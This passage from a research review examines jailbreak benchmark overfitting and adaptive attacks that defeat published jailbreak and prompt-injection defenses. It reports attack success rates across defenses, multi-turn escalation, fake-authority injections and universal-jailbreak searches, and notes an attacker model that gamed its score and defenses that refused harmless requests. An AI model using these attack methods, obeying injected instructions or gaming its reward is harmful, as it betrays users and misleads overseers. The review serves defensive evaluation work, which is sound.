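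Memorization explained only part of the overfitting. A model that has memorized a text tends to assign it a high probability. Zhang and colleagues found that models which assigned GSM8K's problems a higher probability also tended to have larger gaps, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the most overfitted models assigned the problems a fairly low probability, while a family of models known to have trained on a few of them showed almost no gap. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on similar problems or chose model versions by their GSM8K scores.

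Seven of Young's nine gaps are more than three times as large as any of these. Greater overfitting could be the reason, but so could differences that remain in Young's prompts and that much of the work on GSM1k went into removing. The good results of leading models in mathematics don't carry over to jailbreaks, because a model can pass a jailbreak benchmark just by refusing.

### A matched test for jailbreaks

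A jailbreak version of GSM1k would need new prompts that match the public ones in three respects:

- **Harm:** experts who don't know which prompts are new should find the same kinds and severity of harm in both sets.
- **Difficulty:** models that never trained on the benchmark should fail about equally often on both.
- **Style:** the two sets should have the same mix of attack classes, lengths and cues, and people should be unable to pick out the new prompts.

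The surest way to match two sets of prompts is to write them all together and publish a random half, so that any difference in difficulty is due to chance. It is too late to do this for AdvBench or HarmBench. New prompts written to match them will never do so exactly, so the tester needs a comparison model to measure the remaining difference, ideally one that finished training before the benchmark appeared.

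Suppose an older model and a newer one produce these invented ASRs:

| | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, trained before the benchmark | 50% | 56% | 6 points |
| Newer model, under test | 4% | 30% | 26 points |

The older model can't have overfitted to the benchmark, so its 6-point gap suggests that the new prompts are slightly harder. Subtracting it from the newer model's gap gives an estimate of overfitting, known as a difference in differences:

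(30 − 4) − (56 − 50) = 20 points

Without overfitting, the newer model's ASR on the public prompts would have been about 24% instead of 4%. That is still much lower than the older model's 50%, so by this estimate just over half of the apparent improvement was real (26 of 46 points).

This calculation assumes that, without overfitting, both models' ASR would be 6 points higher on the new prompts. That assumption breaks down when successful attacks are rare. Suppose the newer model's ASR were 1% on the public prompts and 5% on the new ones. Subtraction would give 4 − 6 = −2 points, which suggests no overfitting, even though the ASR is five times higher on the new prompts. In such cases, it is better to compare odds, the ratio of successful attacks to failed ones. The older model's odds rise from 1 to 1.27, a factor of 1.27. Dividing the newer model's odds on the new prompts by 1.27 gives an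 expected ASR of 4% on the public ones. The actual ASR is 1%, so the estimated overfitting is 3 points. In the original example, the odds method gives 21 points, almost the same as subtraction.

Small samples also make the estimate imprecise, because it combines the errors of four measurements. With 200 prompts in each set and independent results, the 95% margin of error on the 20-point estimate would be about 12 points. Reducing it to 5 points would take more than 1,100 prompts per set, and Young wrote only 145.

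One comparison model may also be unusual. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, use many. They test a group of reference models on the original benchmark and on a similar one, then fit a curve that predicts the score on the original from the score on the other. Their measure of contamination is

excess score = actual score on the original benchmark − score predicted by the curve

In an illustration by Dekoninck and colleagues, a model scores 60% on the similar benchmark, which predicts 37% on the original. It scores 72% on the original, an excess of 35 points. They can also distinguish between kinds of overfitting by changing the similar benchmark. An excess over a rephrased version indicates that the model memorized the wording, while an excess only over a different benchmark for the same skill is milder and may have an innocent cause. To check the method, they deliberately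 trained models on benchmark questions. It detected 98% of the models that did better on the questions they had trained on than on others from the same benchmark.

Dekoninck and colleagues tested their method on mathematics, science and general knowledge. It would be harder to use on jailbreaks because it detects only models that have overfitted more than the reference models. AdvBench has been public since 2023, so most current models may have trained on its requests or similar ones. If all the reference models had overfitted equally, the method would treat their inflated scores as normal.

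### How the jailbreak studies compare with this standard

None of the jailbreak experiments described here has both matched new prompts and a comparison model that never trained on the public ones:

| Study | New prompts | Match with the public prompts | Unexposed comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* | 145 | Different style and a different share of harmless prompts | None |
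| Golchin and Wetter | Rewritten versions of public requests | Same intended harm, different style | None |
| Fomin | None | Not applicable | Classifiers retrained without each dataset |
| Zhang and colleagues (mathematics) | 1,205 | Close, with several checks | Two older models |

Fomin comes closest to isolating the effect of training, because the experiment changes the classifier's training data instead of comparing two very different sets of prompts. For the six datasets with official test prompts, leaving a dataset out of training lowered accuracy on it by 1 to 25 points. These figures are approximate, because the two accuracies come from different samples of each dataset. They also apply to simple classifiers, not to a chat model's refusals. Removing 14 of the shortcuts identified in the classifiers changed the overall result by only 0.1 points, so Fomin doesn't claim that the shortcuts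 caused the drop.

Outsiders could run a matched test on an old model whose weights are public, provided that it refuses some harmful requests and answers others. If it failed on nearly everything, they couldn't tell which set of prompts was harder. An older model may also fail to understand a complicated prompt that a newer one would answer. A developer could avoid this problem by training two copies of a small model, one with prompts derived from the benchmark and one without, and testing both on the public and the new prompts. If the gap between the public and new scores were the same for both copies, the developer would have good evidence that training on those prompts had not inflated the public score, though not that the model would withstand attacks adapted to its defenses.

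## Published defenses retested with adaptive attacks

Researchers who propose a defense usually test it themselves, often with attacks that predate it. A low attack success rate (ASR) on these tests doesn't show whether the defense would withstand attackers who study it and revise their attacks to get around it. Other researchers have retested dozens of published defenses with these adaptive attacks, and most of the defenses failed.

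### Lessons from image classifiers

The practice of retesting published defenses with adaptive attacks comes from research on image classifiers. An attacker can make an "adversarial image" by changing pixels so slightly that people see no difference, yet the classifier gives the wrong label. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference. The defenses' inventors had all claimed robustness even against attackers with full access to the classifier. Athalye and colleagues got past six defenses completely and one partly. They couldn't refute the claims for the other two, both of which trained the classifier on adversarial images.

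The seven weaker methods all made the gradient useless, for example by adding randomness. The gradient is the direction in which small changes to the image increase the classifier's error fastest, and the standard attack follows it. That attack therefore failed, even though damaging changes to the image still existed. Athalye and colleagues found those changes by approximating the gradient. One method, which randomly resized images, had kept 32.8% accuracy in its inventors' strongest test, and they had dismissed a stronger test as computationally impossible. Accuracy fell to zero when Athalye and colleagues ran a stronger attack.

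They concluded that a tester has to design the attack after the defense is complete and with full knowledge of how it works. If the developers then change the defense, they need a new attack, just as they would need a new test set after tuning a model on the old one. One group of developers replied that their defense might do better against an attacker who didn't know its exact settings.

By 2020 almost every new defense paper included some adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen of these newer defenses and circumvented all of them. Most were no more robust than an undefended classifier. Many developers had reused an adaptive attack from an earlier defense without changing it to fit their own. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so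 Tramèr and colleagues argued that researchers must tailor the attack to each defense and can't fully automate the work. All but one of the development teams acknowledged the results, and the other didn't respond. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, not at random, but they published the result for every defense they picked.

Advice about testing can also suffer a Goodhart effect. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of a useless gradient and cautioned that the signs might miss some cases. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, report that researchers had begun to use five such signs as a sufficient test, so a defense with none of them seemed sound even though it could still have a useless gradient.

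### Human testers against four jailbreak defenses

In August 2024, Li, Han and colleagues retested four language-model jailbreak defenses by having experienced red-teamers attack them through a chat window (*LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*). The testers could send as many messages as they liked and adapt to each reply. Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 HarmBench requests, and each person had 30 minutes per request. An attack counted as successful only if the tester, then a human reviewer, and finally GPT-4o judged it successful.

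For comparison, Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks, each limited to a single message. The combined figure counts a request as a failure if any of the six succeeded:

| Defense | Six automated attacks combined | Human testers |
|---|---|---|
| RR, the published circuit-breaker method | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT, latent adversarial training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA, a form of refusal training | 68.3% | 87.9% |
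| CYGNET, a commercial circuit-breaker model | 0%, from its developers' own tests | 70.4% |

In their abstract, Li and colleagues contrast human attackers' success rates above 70% with the single-digit rates previously reported for the defenses. Human attackers did exceed 70% against DERTA, LAT and CYGNET. RR did better, but people still got past it on about half of the requests. DERTA was already weak against the automated attacks, so the contrast is best supported for LAT and CYGNET.

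The automated results also ranked the defenses unreliably. CYGNET looked stronger than RR against automated attacks but did worse against human attackers. In the ImageNet study, by contrast, the ranking of classifiers hardly changed on new images. The reversal between CYGNET and RR isn't conclusive, because CYGNET's automated figures came from its developers and the human teams varied in skill.

The gap between people and automated attacks has several possible causes. People had multiple turns and a choice of settings, and their work cost far more. About 92% of successful conversations took more than one turn, but Li and colleagues didn't test how the same people would have done with a single message. The researchers' employer, Scale AI, also sells red-teaming services, so it has an interest in showing that human testers find more. Still, a successful jailbreak took 13 to 17 minutes on average,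 depending on the defense, and an ordinary misuser with some skill could easily spend that long.

Several testers also complained that the defended models refused harmless requests or answered them with gibberish. One found that a general question about medicine could set off the RR defense. These defenses therefore gained some of their robustness by making the models less useful to ordinary users.

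### Separating adaptation from a stronger attack

The attack in an adaptive retest is usually both aimed at the defense and stronger in general. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, provide some evidence that aiming matters by itself. They tested eight defenses against prompt injection, which relies on hidden instructions, using two small open models and 100 test cases. The attackers had full access to the model and the defense.

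Adaptive attacks succeeded against each of the eight defenses in more than half of cases. On the Llama 3 model, the original attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time without a defense, so much of the increase came from stronger attacks. For two defenses, Zhan and colleagues also tested an optimized attack that was not adapted to the defense. Against a defense that paraphrases outside text before the model reads it, this attack succeeded in 8% of cases on Llama 3, while the adapted version succeeded in 54%. Against a defense that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, adaptation raised the rate from 22% to 61%.

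Zhan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on failed attacks from the same benchmark to teach it to ignore injected instructions. On Vicuna, this cut the success rate of the original attacks from 56% to 12%, but adaptive attacks still succeeded more than 50% of the time.

### Twelve defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*

*The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, is the broadest retest so far. It first appeared in October 2025 and was on the program of USENIX Security 2026. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, retested 12 recent defenses of four types. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on attacks, some use filters to try to detect attacks in what the model reads or writes, and the rest rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

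Nasr and colleagues used four classes of attack:

- **Gradient-based:** a program uses the model's internal calculations to improve an attack.
- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacker model learns from the scores that its attempts receive.
- **Search:** a language model proposes many candidates and refines the most promising ones.
- **Human red-teaming:** people write attacks and revise them after seeing the results.

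The researchers tested each defense only with the classes of attack they expected to work against it. They distinguished three levels of access: full access to the model, access to its outputs with their probabilities, and access to the output text alone. The reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defense's paper, and the search attacker received the filters' confidence scores. For the human attacks, more than 500 people entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. Entrants could see the model's reasoning and actions but did not know which defense, if any, they were facing.

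The original papers reported ASRs near zero for most of the defenses. The table gives the retest results. For the eight defenses tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injections against AI agents, it shows the ASRs of both the search attack and AgentDojo's own fixed attack. These tests used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model, except for MetaSecAlign, which is itself a trained model.

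| Defense | Approach | Tested against | Fixed AgentDojo attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Prompt | Jailbreaks | Not applicable | 98% on HarmBench |
| Circuit Breakers | Training | Jailbreaks | Not applicable | 100% on HarmBench |
| Spotlighting | Prompt | Prompt injection | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompt | Prompt injection | 21% | 95% |
| StruQ | Training | Prompt injection | Not applicable | 100% |
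| MetaSecAlign | Training | Prompt injection | 5% (2% originally reported) | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector | Filter | Prompt injection | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Filter | Prompt injection | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Filter | Prompt injection | 28% | 90% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden test | Prompt injection | Not applicable | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
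| MELON | Hidden test | Prompt injection | 0% | 89% |

Only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks, so most of this evidence applies to jailbreak benchmarks only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because the defenses use similar methods, but success is easier to measure in prompt-injection tests, where a program can check whether the agent sent a forbidden email. In jailbreak tests, a judge has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Nasr and colleagues checked every successful attack by hand because their reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes raised its score without achieving its goal.

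The Circuit Breakers result is especially useful because Li and colleagues had tested the same method under the name RR. The defense failed on 8.3% of HarmBench requests against six automated attacks combined, 51.7% against human attackers and 100% against an attacker trained on its responses. The settings and judges differed, so these figures don't show exactly how much each kind of attack adds, but the 8.3% figure alone would have made the defense look much stronger than it was.

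For some of the other defenses, the contrast between old and new results is less striking than it first appears. Nasr and colleagues write that the two prompt-based defenses had ASRs as low as 1% against AgentDojo's fixed attack. In their detailed results, Spotlighting had a 1% ASR only when added to MetaSecAlign. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the ASR was 28% with Spotlighting and 30% with no defense, so Spotlighting did little there even against the fixed attack.

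### Fixed attacks before and after training

A large gap between a fixed and an adaptive attack doesn't prove that anyone overfitted to the fixed one, which may simply be weak. Results for undefended models help to separate the two explanations. MetaSecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist standard templates for prompt injection, and Nasr and colleagues tested both models. They also tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini without any added defense:

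| Model | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median tries before a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

MetaSecAlign's training lowered the fixed attack's ASR by 30 points but the search attack's by only 4. The 4-point drop is about three of the 80 test cases and could be chance. This pattern closely resembles the earlier invented example, in which training on public attacks barely helped against others. AgentDojo's fixed attack is a standard template, so training on templates should help most against it, even if MetaSecAlign wasn't trained on AgentDojo.

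The training did slow the search attack, however, raising the median number of tries in successful cases from 14 to 37. An ASR close to 100% can hide this progress, because a success on the last permitted try counts as much as one on the first.

A fixed attack can reveal little about a model's robustness, even when the model has no separate defense. On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack succeeded in none of 80 cases, while the search attack succeeded on 75%. If the cases are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 4% on the fixed attack's success rate. OpenAI may have trained the model on similar attacks, but a fixed attack that was just too old or too weak would produce the same result.

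### Precomputed attacks and attacks made during training

Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign all train on attacks prepared with set rules and optimization methods. Nasr and colleagues explain their failure by comparing it with image classifiers, where training on a precomputed list of attacks also generalized poorly. In simplified form, such training minimizes

average loss(model, a), over the attacks a in a fixed list

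Training a model against a list of known attacks uses a loss that is high when an attack works. The attacks on the list came from probing an earlier model or from a standard method. As training proceeds, the model stops failing on them, and the list no longer contains its weak points. Further training on the same list does little to find the weaknesses that remain.

A developer can instead generate attacks inside the training loop. At each step, an attack algorithm looks for whatever works best against the current model, the developer trains on the result, and the search begins again:

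minimize, over models, the average of [ max loss(model, x, a), over all permitted attacks a on input x ]

A model can't lower the maximum in this formula just by blocking known attacks, because the algorithm will search for another attack that works.

Two of the nine image defenses from 2018 can be roughly compared. One trained mostly on adversarial images made for an earlier model, plus some from quick, weak attacks on the current model, and kept 16% accuracy under a strong attack. The other generated strong attacks on the current model during training and kept over 70% accuracy for pixel changes of the same size. The methods also differed in other ways, so the choice of training attacks may not explain the whole gap.

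Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from attacks generated against it during training, has limits too. When Athalye and colleagues allowed pixel changes twice as large, the better method's accuracy was only 47%. It also offered limited protection against kinds of change that were missing from its training. The attack used in training also has to be strong. Another group combined adversarial training with an encoding of the image and reported 80% accuracy, but their attack handled the encoding badly. A better attack reduced accuracy to 30%, lower than for a classifier trained adversarially without the encoding.

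Adaptive testing is harder for language models than for image models. Image researchers could define the permitted attacks as all pixel changes below a certain size and use the gradient to search that set quickly. Nobody has an equally precise definition of all possible jailbreaks. Searching text also takes a lot of compute. One common gradient method uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 each) to optimize a short piece of text, and a developer would have to repeat the search as the model changed.

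In-loop training for language models therefore tends to use weaker or narrower attacks, and its results have been mixed at best. Data Sentinel trained its detector with a min-max objective to catch adaptive attacks, but the reinforcement-learning attacker still beat it. A newer method, *CoER* (2026), trains an attacker model and a defender model against each other. The defender faces earlier versions of the attacker as well as the current one, which should make it harder for old attacks to start working again. Whether this produces general robustness depends on how closely the trained attacker resembles later human and automated attackers.

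### Budgets, access and combinations of defenses

The testers may have had more time, computing power and information than real attackers do. Nasr and colleagues placed no practical limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computation that would take. This is normal in computer security, but a defense that makes attacks require a hundred times more computation may be valuable even if it eventually fails.

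However, the attacks often succeeded after few attempts. The search attack could make up to 800 queries per case, but its median success took fewer than 40 against seven of the eight AgentDojo defenses, using Gemini 2.5 Pro or, for MetaSecAlign, the trained model. The median against PIGuard was 46. These medians understate the effort because they exclude cases where the search never succeeded, and each query also required computation by the language model that proposed the attacks. Even so, a few dozen attempts is a modest number for someone with a specific aim, unless the provider notices and suspends the account.

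The competition provides better evidence that a defense can make attacks harder. In one challenge, 11.1% of submissions against Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning succeeded without a defense and 0.4% with MELON. If submissions were independent, an attacker would need about 6 tries for an even chance of success without MELON and about 170 with it. But MELON did not lower the success rate against GPT-5 at a low reasoning setting (1.9% without it, 2.4% with it), and in most cases attacks succeeded more often with PromptGuard than with no defense. Participants also kept shortening attacks that already worked, because shorter ones earned more points, so these rates are only a rough guide to difficulty.

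The objection about access is stronger for some results than for others. The search attack might have done worse against the filters without their confidence scores, which a commercial service wouldn't normally show users. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the ASR was 76% when the attacker didn't know how the defense worked and 95% when it did, so secrecy helped but not enough. The human participants had no description of the defenses either. On 29 combinations of task, model and defense that both people and the search attack tried, at least one person succeeded every time, while the search succeeded on 69%. The best individual succeeded on 75%. The group result is the right measure if attackers share what works, but it exaggerates what a single attacker could do.

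Zhan and colleagues suggested that several defenses might work together even if each fails alone. Nasr and colleagues mostly tested defenses one at a time, but they also combined two by adding external defenses to MetaSecAlign. The ASR against PIGuard was 64% with MetaSecAlign and 61% with ordinary Llama 3.3. Against Model Armor, it was 82% with both. The combinations did slow the search. With MetaSecAlign, the median successful attack took 93 tries instead of 45 against PIGuard, and 70 instead of 22 against Model Armor. Commercial products may combine more layers and also monitor accounts, so these results don't establish that layered protection fails.

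The adaptive ASRs are not a sound basis for ranking the 12 defenses, because the defenses faced different attacks on different benchmarks and ASR doesn't measure how much a defense impairs ordinary tasks. PIGuard has the lowest ASR in the table, at 71%, but it reduced the share of ordinary AgentDojo tasks that Gemini 2.5 Pro completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the filters would keep their small advantage if tuned to raise fewer false alarms.

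One of the testers, Chawin Sitawarin, helped create StruQ, and another, Sander Schulhoff, wrote the guide that the paper cites for Prompt Sandwiching. This makes it less likely that those two defenses failed because the testers misunderstood them. Before publishing their 2024 human study, Li and colleagues showed their results to the inventors of the four defenses in it, but they don't report whether the inventors agreed.

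### Defenses that have held up

Nasr and colleagues left out one family of defenses because their attacks would almost certainly have failed against it. In these "plan-then-execute" systems, the model decides which actions to take before it reads any outside material, so instructions hidden in that material can't add a new action to the plan. The best-known example is CaMeL, which several of the same researchers had helped design. The finding that all 12 tested defenses failed therefore doesn't apply to this family. Nasr and colleagues don't consider such systems a complete solution, since many tasks require the model to read something before it can decide what to do.

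This approach is hard to apply to jailbreaks because the user is the attacker, so the system has no trusted request to plan from.

Other defenses act outside the model by checking each action against fixed rules. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing these defenses with an attacker who knows the rules and optimizes against them. It names CaMeL and Progent, an open-source system, as targets, and leaves open whether their reported attack success rates would stay low under this test.

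*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defended configurations against an attacker that revised its strategy over hundreds of rounds to extract secrets. Every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. In separate tests with their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also leaked all the secrets, although Claude took longer. One defense, which used ordinary program code to check each response before the user saw it, allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks. This may be the best result under adaptive attack in 2026.

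If the 15,000 attacks had been independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.02%. But the attacker built each round on earlier ones, and a different attacker might have gotten past the filter. If the testers designed the filter themselves, they also had less reason to look for its weaknesses. Even if the result holds, it won't carry over easily to jailbreaks. A developer knows in advance which secrets to look for, but harmful answers can take too many forms to list, and recognizing them usually requires another model, which an attacker can also try to fool.

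Researchers who propose a defense now test it with adaptive attacks more often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) distinguishes fixed from adaptive attackers, assumes that the attacker knows everything about the defense except secret credentials, and requires the agent to finish the user's task despite the attack. This is a much better test than a list of old prompts, but most of the image defenses that failed in 2020 had passed an adaptive test designed by their own inventors. A retest by someone else is stronger evidence because the testers have less to lose if the defense fails. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) is one such retest, and it refines its attacks separately for each defense.

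## Deployed models tested with several kinds of attack

Most of the defenses that failed under adaptive attack were research methods, and commercial products may hold up better. Attacking the same products in different ways is one way to check. If a model's low attack success rate (ASR) on one test comes from general robustness, the model should also do well on other tests, or at least rank similarly.

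### Single prompts and conversations

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 closed models from five companies in two ways. They work for Cisco, which sells AI security products and so has an interest in showing that models need more protection. For the single-turn test, they gave each model the same 2,006 adversarial prompts, or 30,090 in all. In the multi-turn test, the attacker could react to the model's replies, and made 6,986 attacks over 1,456 conversations. The table covers nine of the models, including all eight whose two rates differed by more than 15 points:

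| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Gemini 3 Pro's ASR rose from about 18% on single prompts to 73% on multi-turn attacks, and GPT-5.4's grew ninefold. The five Claude models in the study failed on fewer than 4% of the single prompts but on 11% to 16% of the multi-turn attacks. Amazon's three Nova models resisted multi-turn attacks better than single prompts. Nova 2 Lite failed on about a third of the single prompts, yet it had the lowest multi-turn ASR of all 15 models.

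The single-turn ranking of these nine models predicted their multi-turn ranking poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.40 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). The table exaggerates the disagreement because it includes every model with a large gap. Without Amazon's Nova models, the correlation rises to 0.89. The single-turn test put the remaining models in roughly the same order as the multi-turn test, but gave little idea of how often they would fail in conversation.

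The single-turn test also hid differences between the models that did best on it. GPT-5.4 failed on about 55 of the 2,006 prompts and Claude Opus 4.5 on about 44, a difference small enough to be chance. In conversations, GPT-5.4's ASR was more than twice Claude Opus 4.5's, a gap of over 13 points that is probably too large to be chance.

The Nova results suggest that the two tests differed in more than the number of turns. An attacker in a conversation could always open with a prompt that works on its own, so extra turns alone can't make a model safer. The single prompts worked best for hate speech, profanity and specialized advice, while the conversations covered topics such as murder and the extraction of hidden instructions. Amazon's models may refuse requests on the first set of topics less often than on the second, but this is a guess. The Nova pattern is unusual. All eight open-weight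 models in an earlier Cisco study did worse in conversations, by between 10 and more than 70 points, according to VentureBeat. Still, some of Gemini's 55-point increase could also come from the difference in topics.

The attacker's conversational strategy mattered much less than the choice of model. Conley and Chang compared five strategies, such as role-play and gradual escalation, whose average ASRs ranged only from 20% to 30%. Within each strategy, the ASRs of the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points. Turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast halved its multi-turn ASR, so a published score may not apply to customers who use the same model with different settings.

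Cisco's team chose the prompts partly because they tended to succeed, so the rates don't estimate how often real misuse works. Conley and Chang relied on existing success labels without rechecking them. They counted successes per attack, and each conversation had about five attacks, so the share of conversations with at least one success is probably higher than the multi-turn ASR. They tested models without the filters and instructions that companies add to finished products. In Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, Chang says that such guardrails reduce the risk without eliminating it, but the study didn't measure their effect.

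### The effect of more rounds

In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) keep the scenarios and scoring fixed and vary only the number of rounds, which avoids the problem of changing topics. Their benchmark, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, has 21 scenarios. In each one, a defender model has a task and a rule, such as keeping a password secret. An attacker model writes part of what the defender reads, and a program checks whether the defender's output breaks the rule. If it doesn't, the attacker sees the reply and tries again, up to 15 times. The defender starts each round with no memory of earlier ones. Most scenarios involve prompt injection or leaked data, so the results apply to jailbreaks only by analogy.

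Three models played both roles, in 945 runs altogether:

| Defender | ASR after one round | ASR after up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Both columns come from the same runs, so different requests or a different judge can't explain the increase. A tester who stopped after the first round would have found three almost perfect models. The ASR was still rising at round 15, where Jain and colleagues set the limit to save computing costs. They gave slightly higher figures for 15 rounds in the conference abstract, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

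Jain and colleagues also tested whether the attacker succeeded by learning from earlier attempts or just by making more of them. In three scenarios, an attacker that could see its earlier attempts and the defender's replies succeeded in 13 of 36 runs. An attacker that had the same 15 attempts but couldn't see this record succeeded in none of 36. Success in these scenarios therefore depended on adaptation, whereas in the experiments described earlier, repeating plain requests was enough to get harmful answers from Llama 2.

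When the defender could also remember earlier rounds, the attack success rate on three scenarios fell from 57% to 31%. Adaptive tests of the same model can therefore give different results depending on whether the attacker stays in one conversation or opens a new session for each attempt.

A model's overall ASR poorly predicted how it would do on a particular scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest overall ASR, though its lead over GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. But it leaked the secret password in 30 of 60 runs, compared with 6 for GPT-5.4 and 3 for Gemini. When the attacker faked a message from someone in authority, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 runs, GPT-5.4 in one and Opus in none. In the conference abstract, Jain and colleagues put the agreement between the scenarios' rankings at 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the scenario results rest on only five runs for each pair of models, so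 chance accounts for some of the disagreement. But Jain and colleagues found the same contrast when they repeated the password and authority tests with new runs.

A fix can also work against one kind of attack and not another. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defenders' instructions, telling them to prefer the original task when later text contradicts it. Successful attacks in the fake-authority scenario fell from 13 of 45 to none, while the password scenario stayed at 18 of 45. On a benchmark that contained only fake-authority attacks, the fix would have appeared completely effective.

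They then saved the inputs from 62 successful runs of their adaptive attacks and replayed them as a fixed attack set. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model each attack had originally beaten, but only 12% of the time against the other two models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. Old attacks collected from a weak model can therefore make a stronger one look almost immune, even if its developer has never trained on them.

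### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

The nonprofit FAR.AI published a much larger test of jailbreaks in July 2026. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes 67 techniques, most adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. The techniques include fictional settings, encodings that disguise the request, and fixed follow-up messages. A program can combine them into more than 100 million attacks. FAR.AI tested each model with 1,000 random combinations and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

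The harmful requests cover five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. FAR.AI calls an attack a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one domain. To save money, it first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24 others, and dropped any that succeeded on fewer than half. It ran only the remaining attacks on all 72.

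| Model | Universal jailbreaks from 1,000 random attacks | From 500 expert attacks | Total | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what an attacker would spend. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreaks for the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

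Random and expert attacks exposed the same weak points, with a rank correlation of 0.93 between their success rates across the two weaker models and five domains. This is the closest agreement between two tests in any of these studies, but both searches drew on the same 67 techniques. The result suggests that an inexpensive random search can stand in for an expert who uses the same techniques, but it provides little evidence about an attacker who invents new ones.

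Expert attackers found ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. But in each of the other four domains, they found about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more.

The two zeros don't rule out universal jailbreaks. By the rule of three, finding none in 1,000 random attacks means that up to about 0.3% of the more than 100 million combinations, or about 300,000, could still be universal jailbreaks. The real number may also be zero.

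A universal jailbreak is also a demanding standard. An attack that worked on 70% of the biology requests and on none of the others would count as a failure, although it would be very useful to someone who wanted help with biology. The judge raises the bar further. Compared with human labels, it missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe responses. If those rates held for every attack, the true success rate α needed to reach the threshold would be given by

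0.764 × α + 0.023 × (1 − α) = 0.75, so α ≈ 98%

This probably overstates the difficulty, since hundreds of attacks on Grok passed. But the judge's errors make a zero more likely, and Timm and colleagues acknowledge they may have missed some jailbreaks.

### Why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have scored zero because their safeguards are strong, because the test was too basic to challenge them, because their developers had prepared for documented techniques, or for more than one of these reasons.

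The main evidence for strong safeguards is the comparison with Grok and Gemini, which faced the same attacks. The two stronger models did better even though FAR.AI screened them at a medium reasoning level, which generally makes a model easier to jailbreak than the high level it used for Grok and Gemini. Timm and colleagues attribute the difference to more than a year of work by Anthropic and OpenAI on layers of protection, including filters that check both user messages and model answers. The security company F5 got a similar order with its own test. In its *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), Fable 5 entered the security ranking at the top and Grok 4.5 at the bottom.

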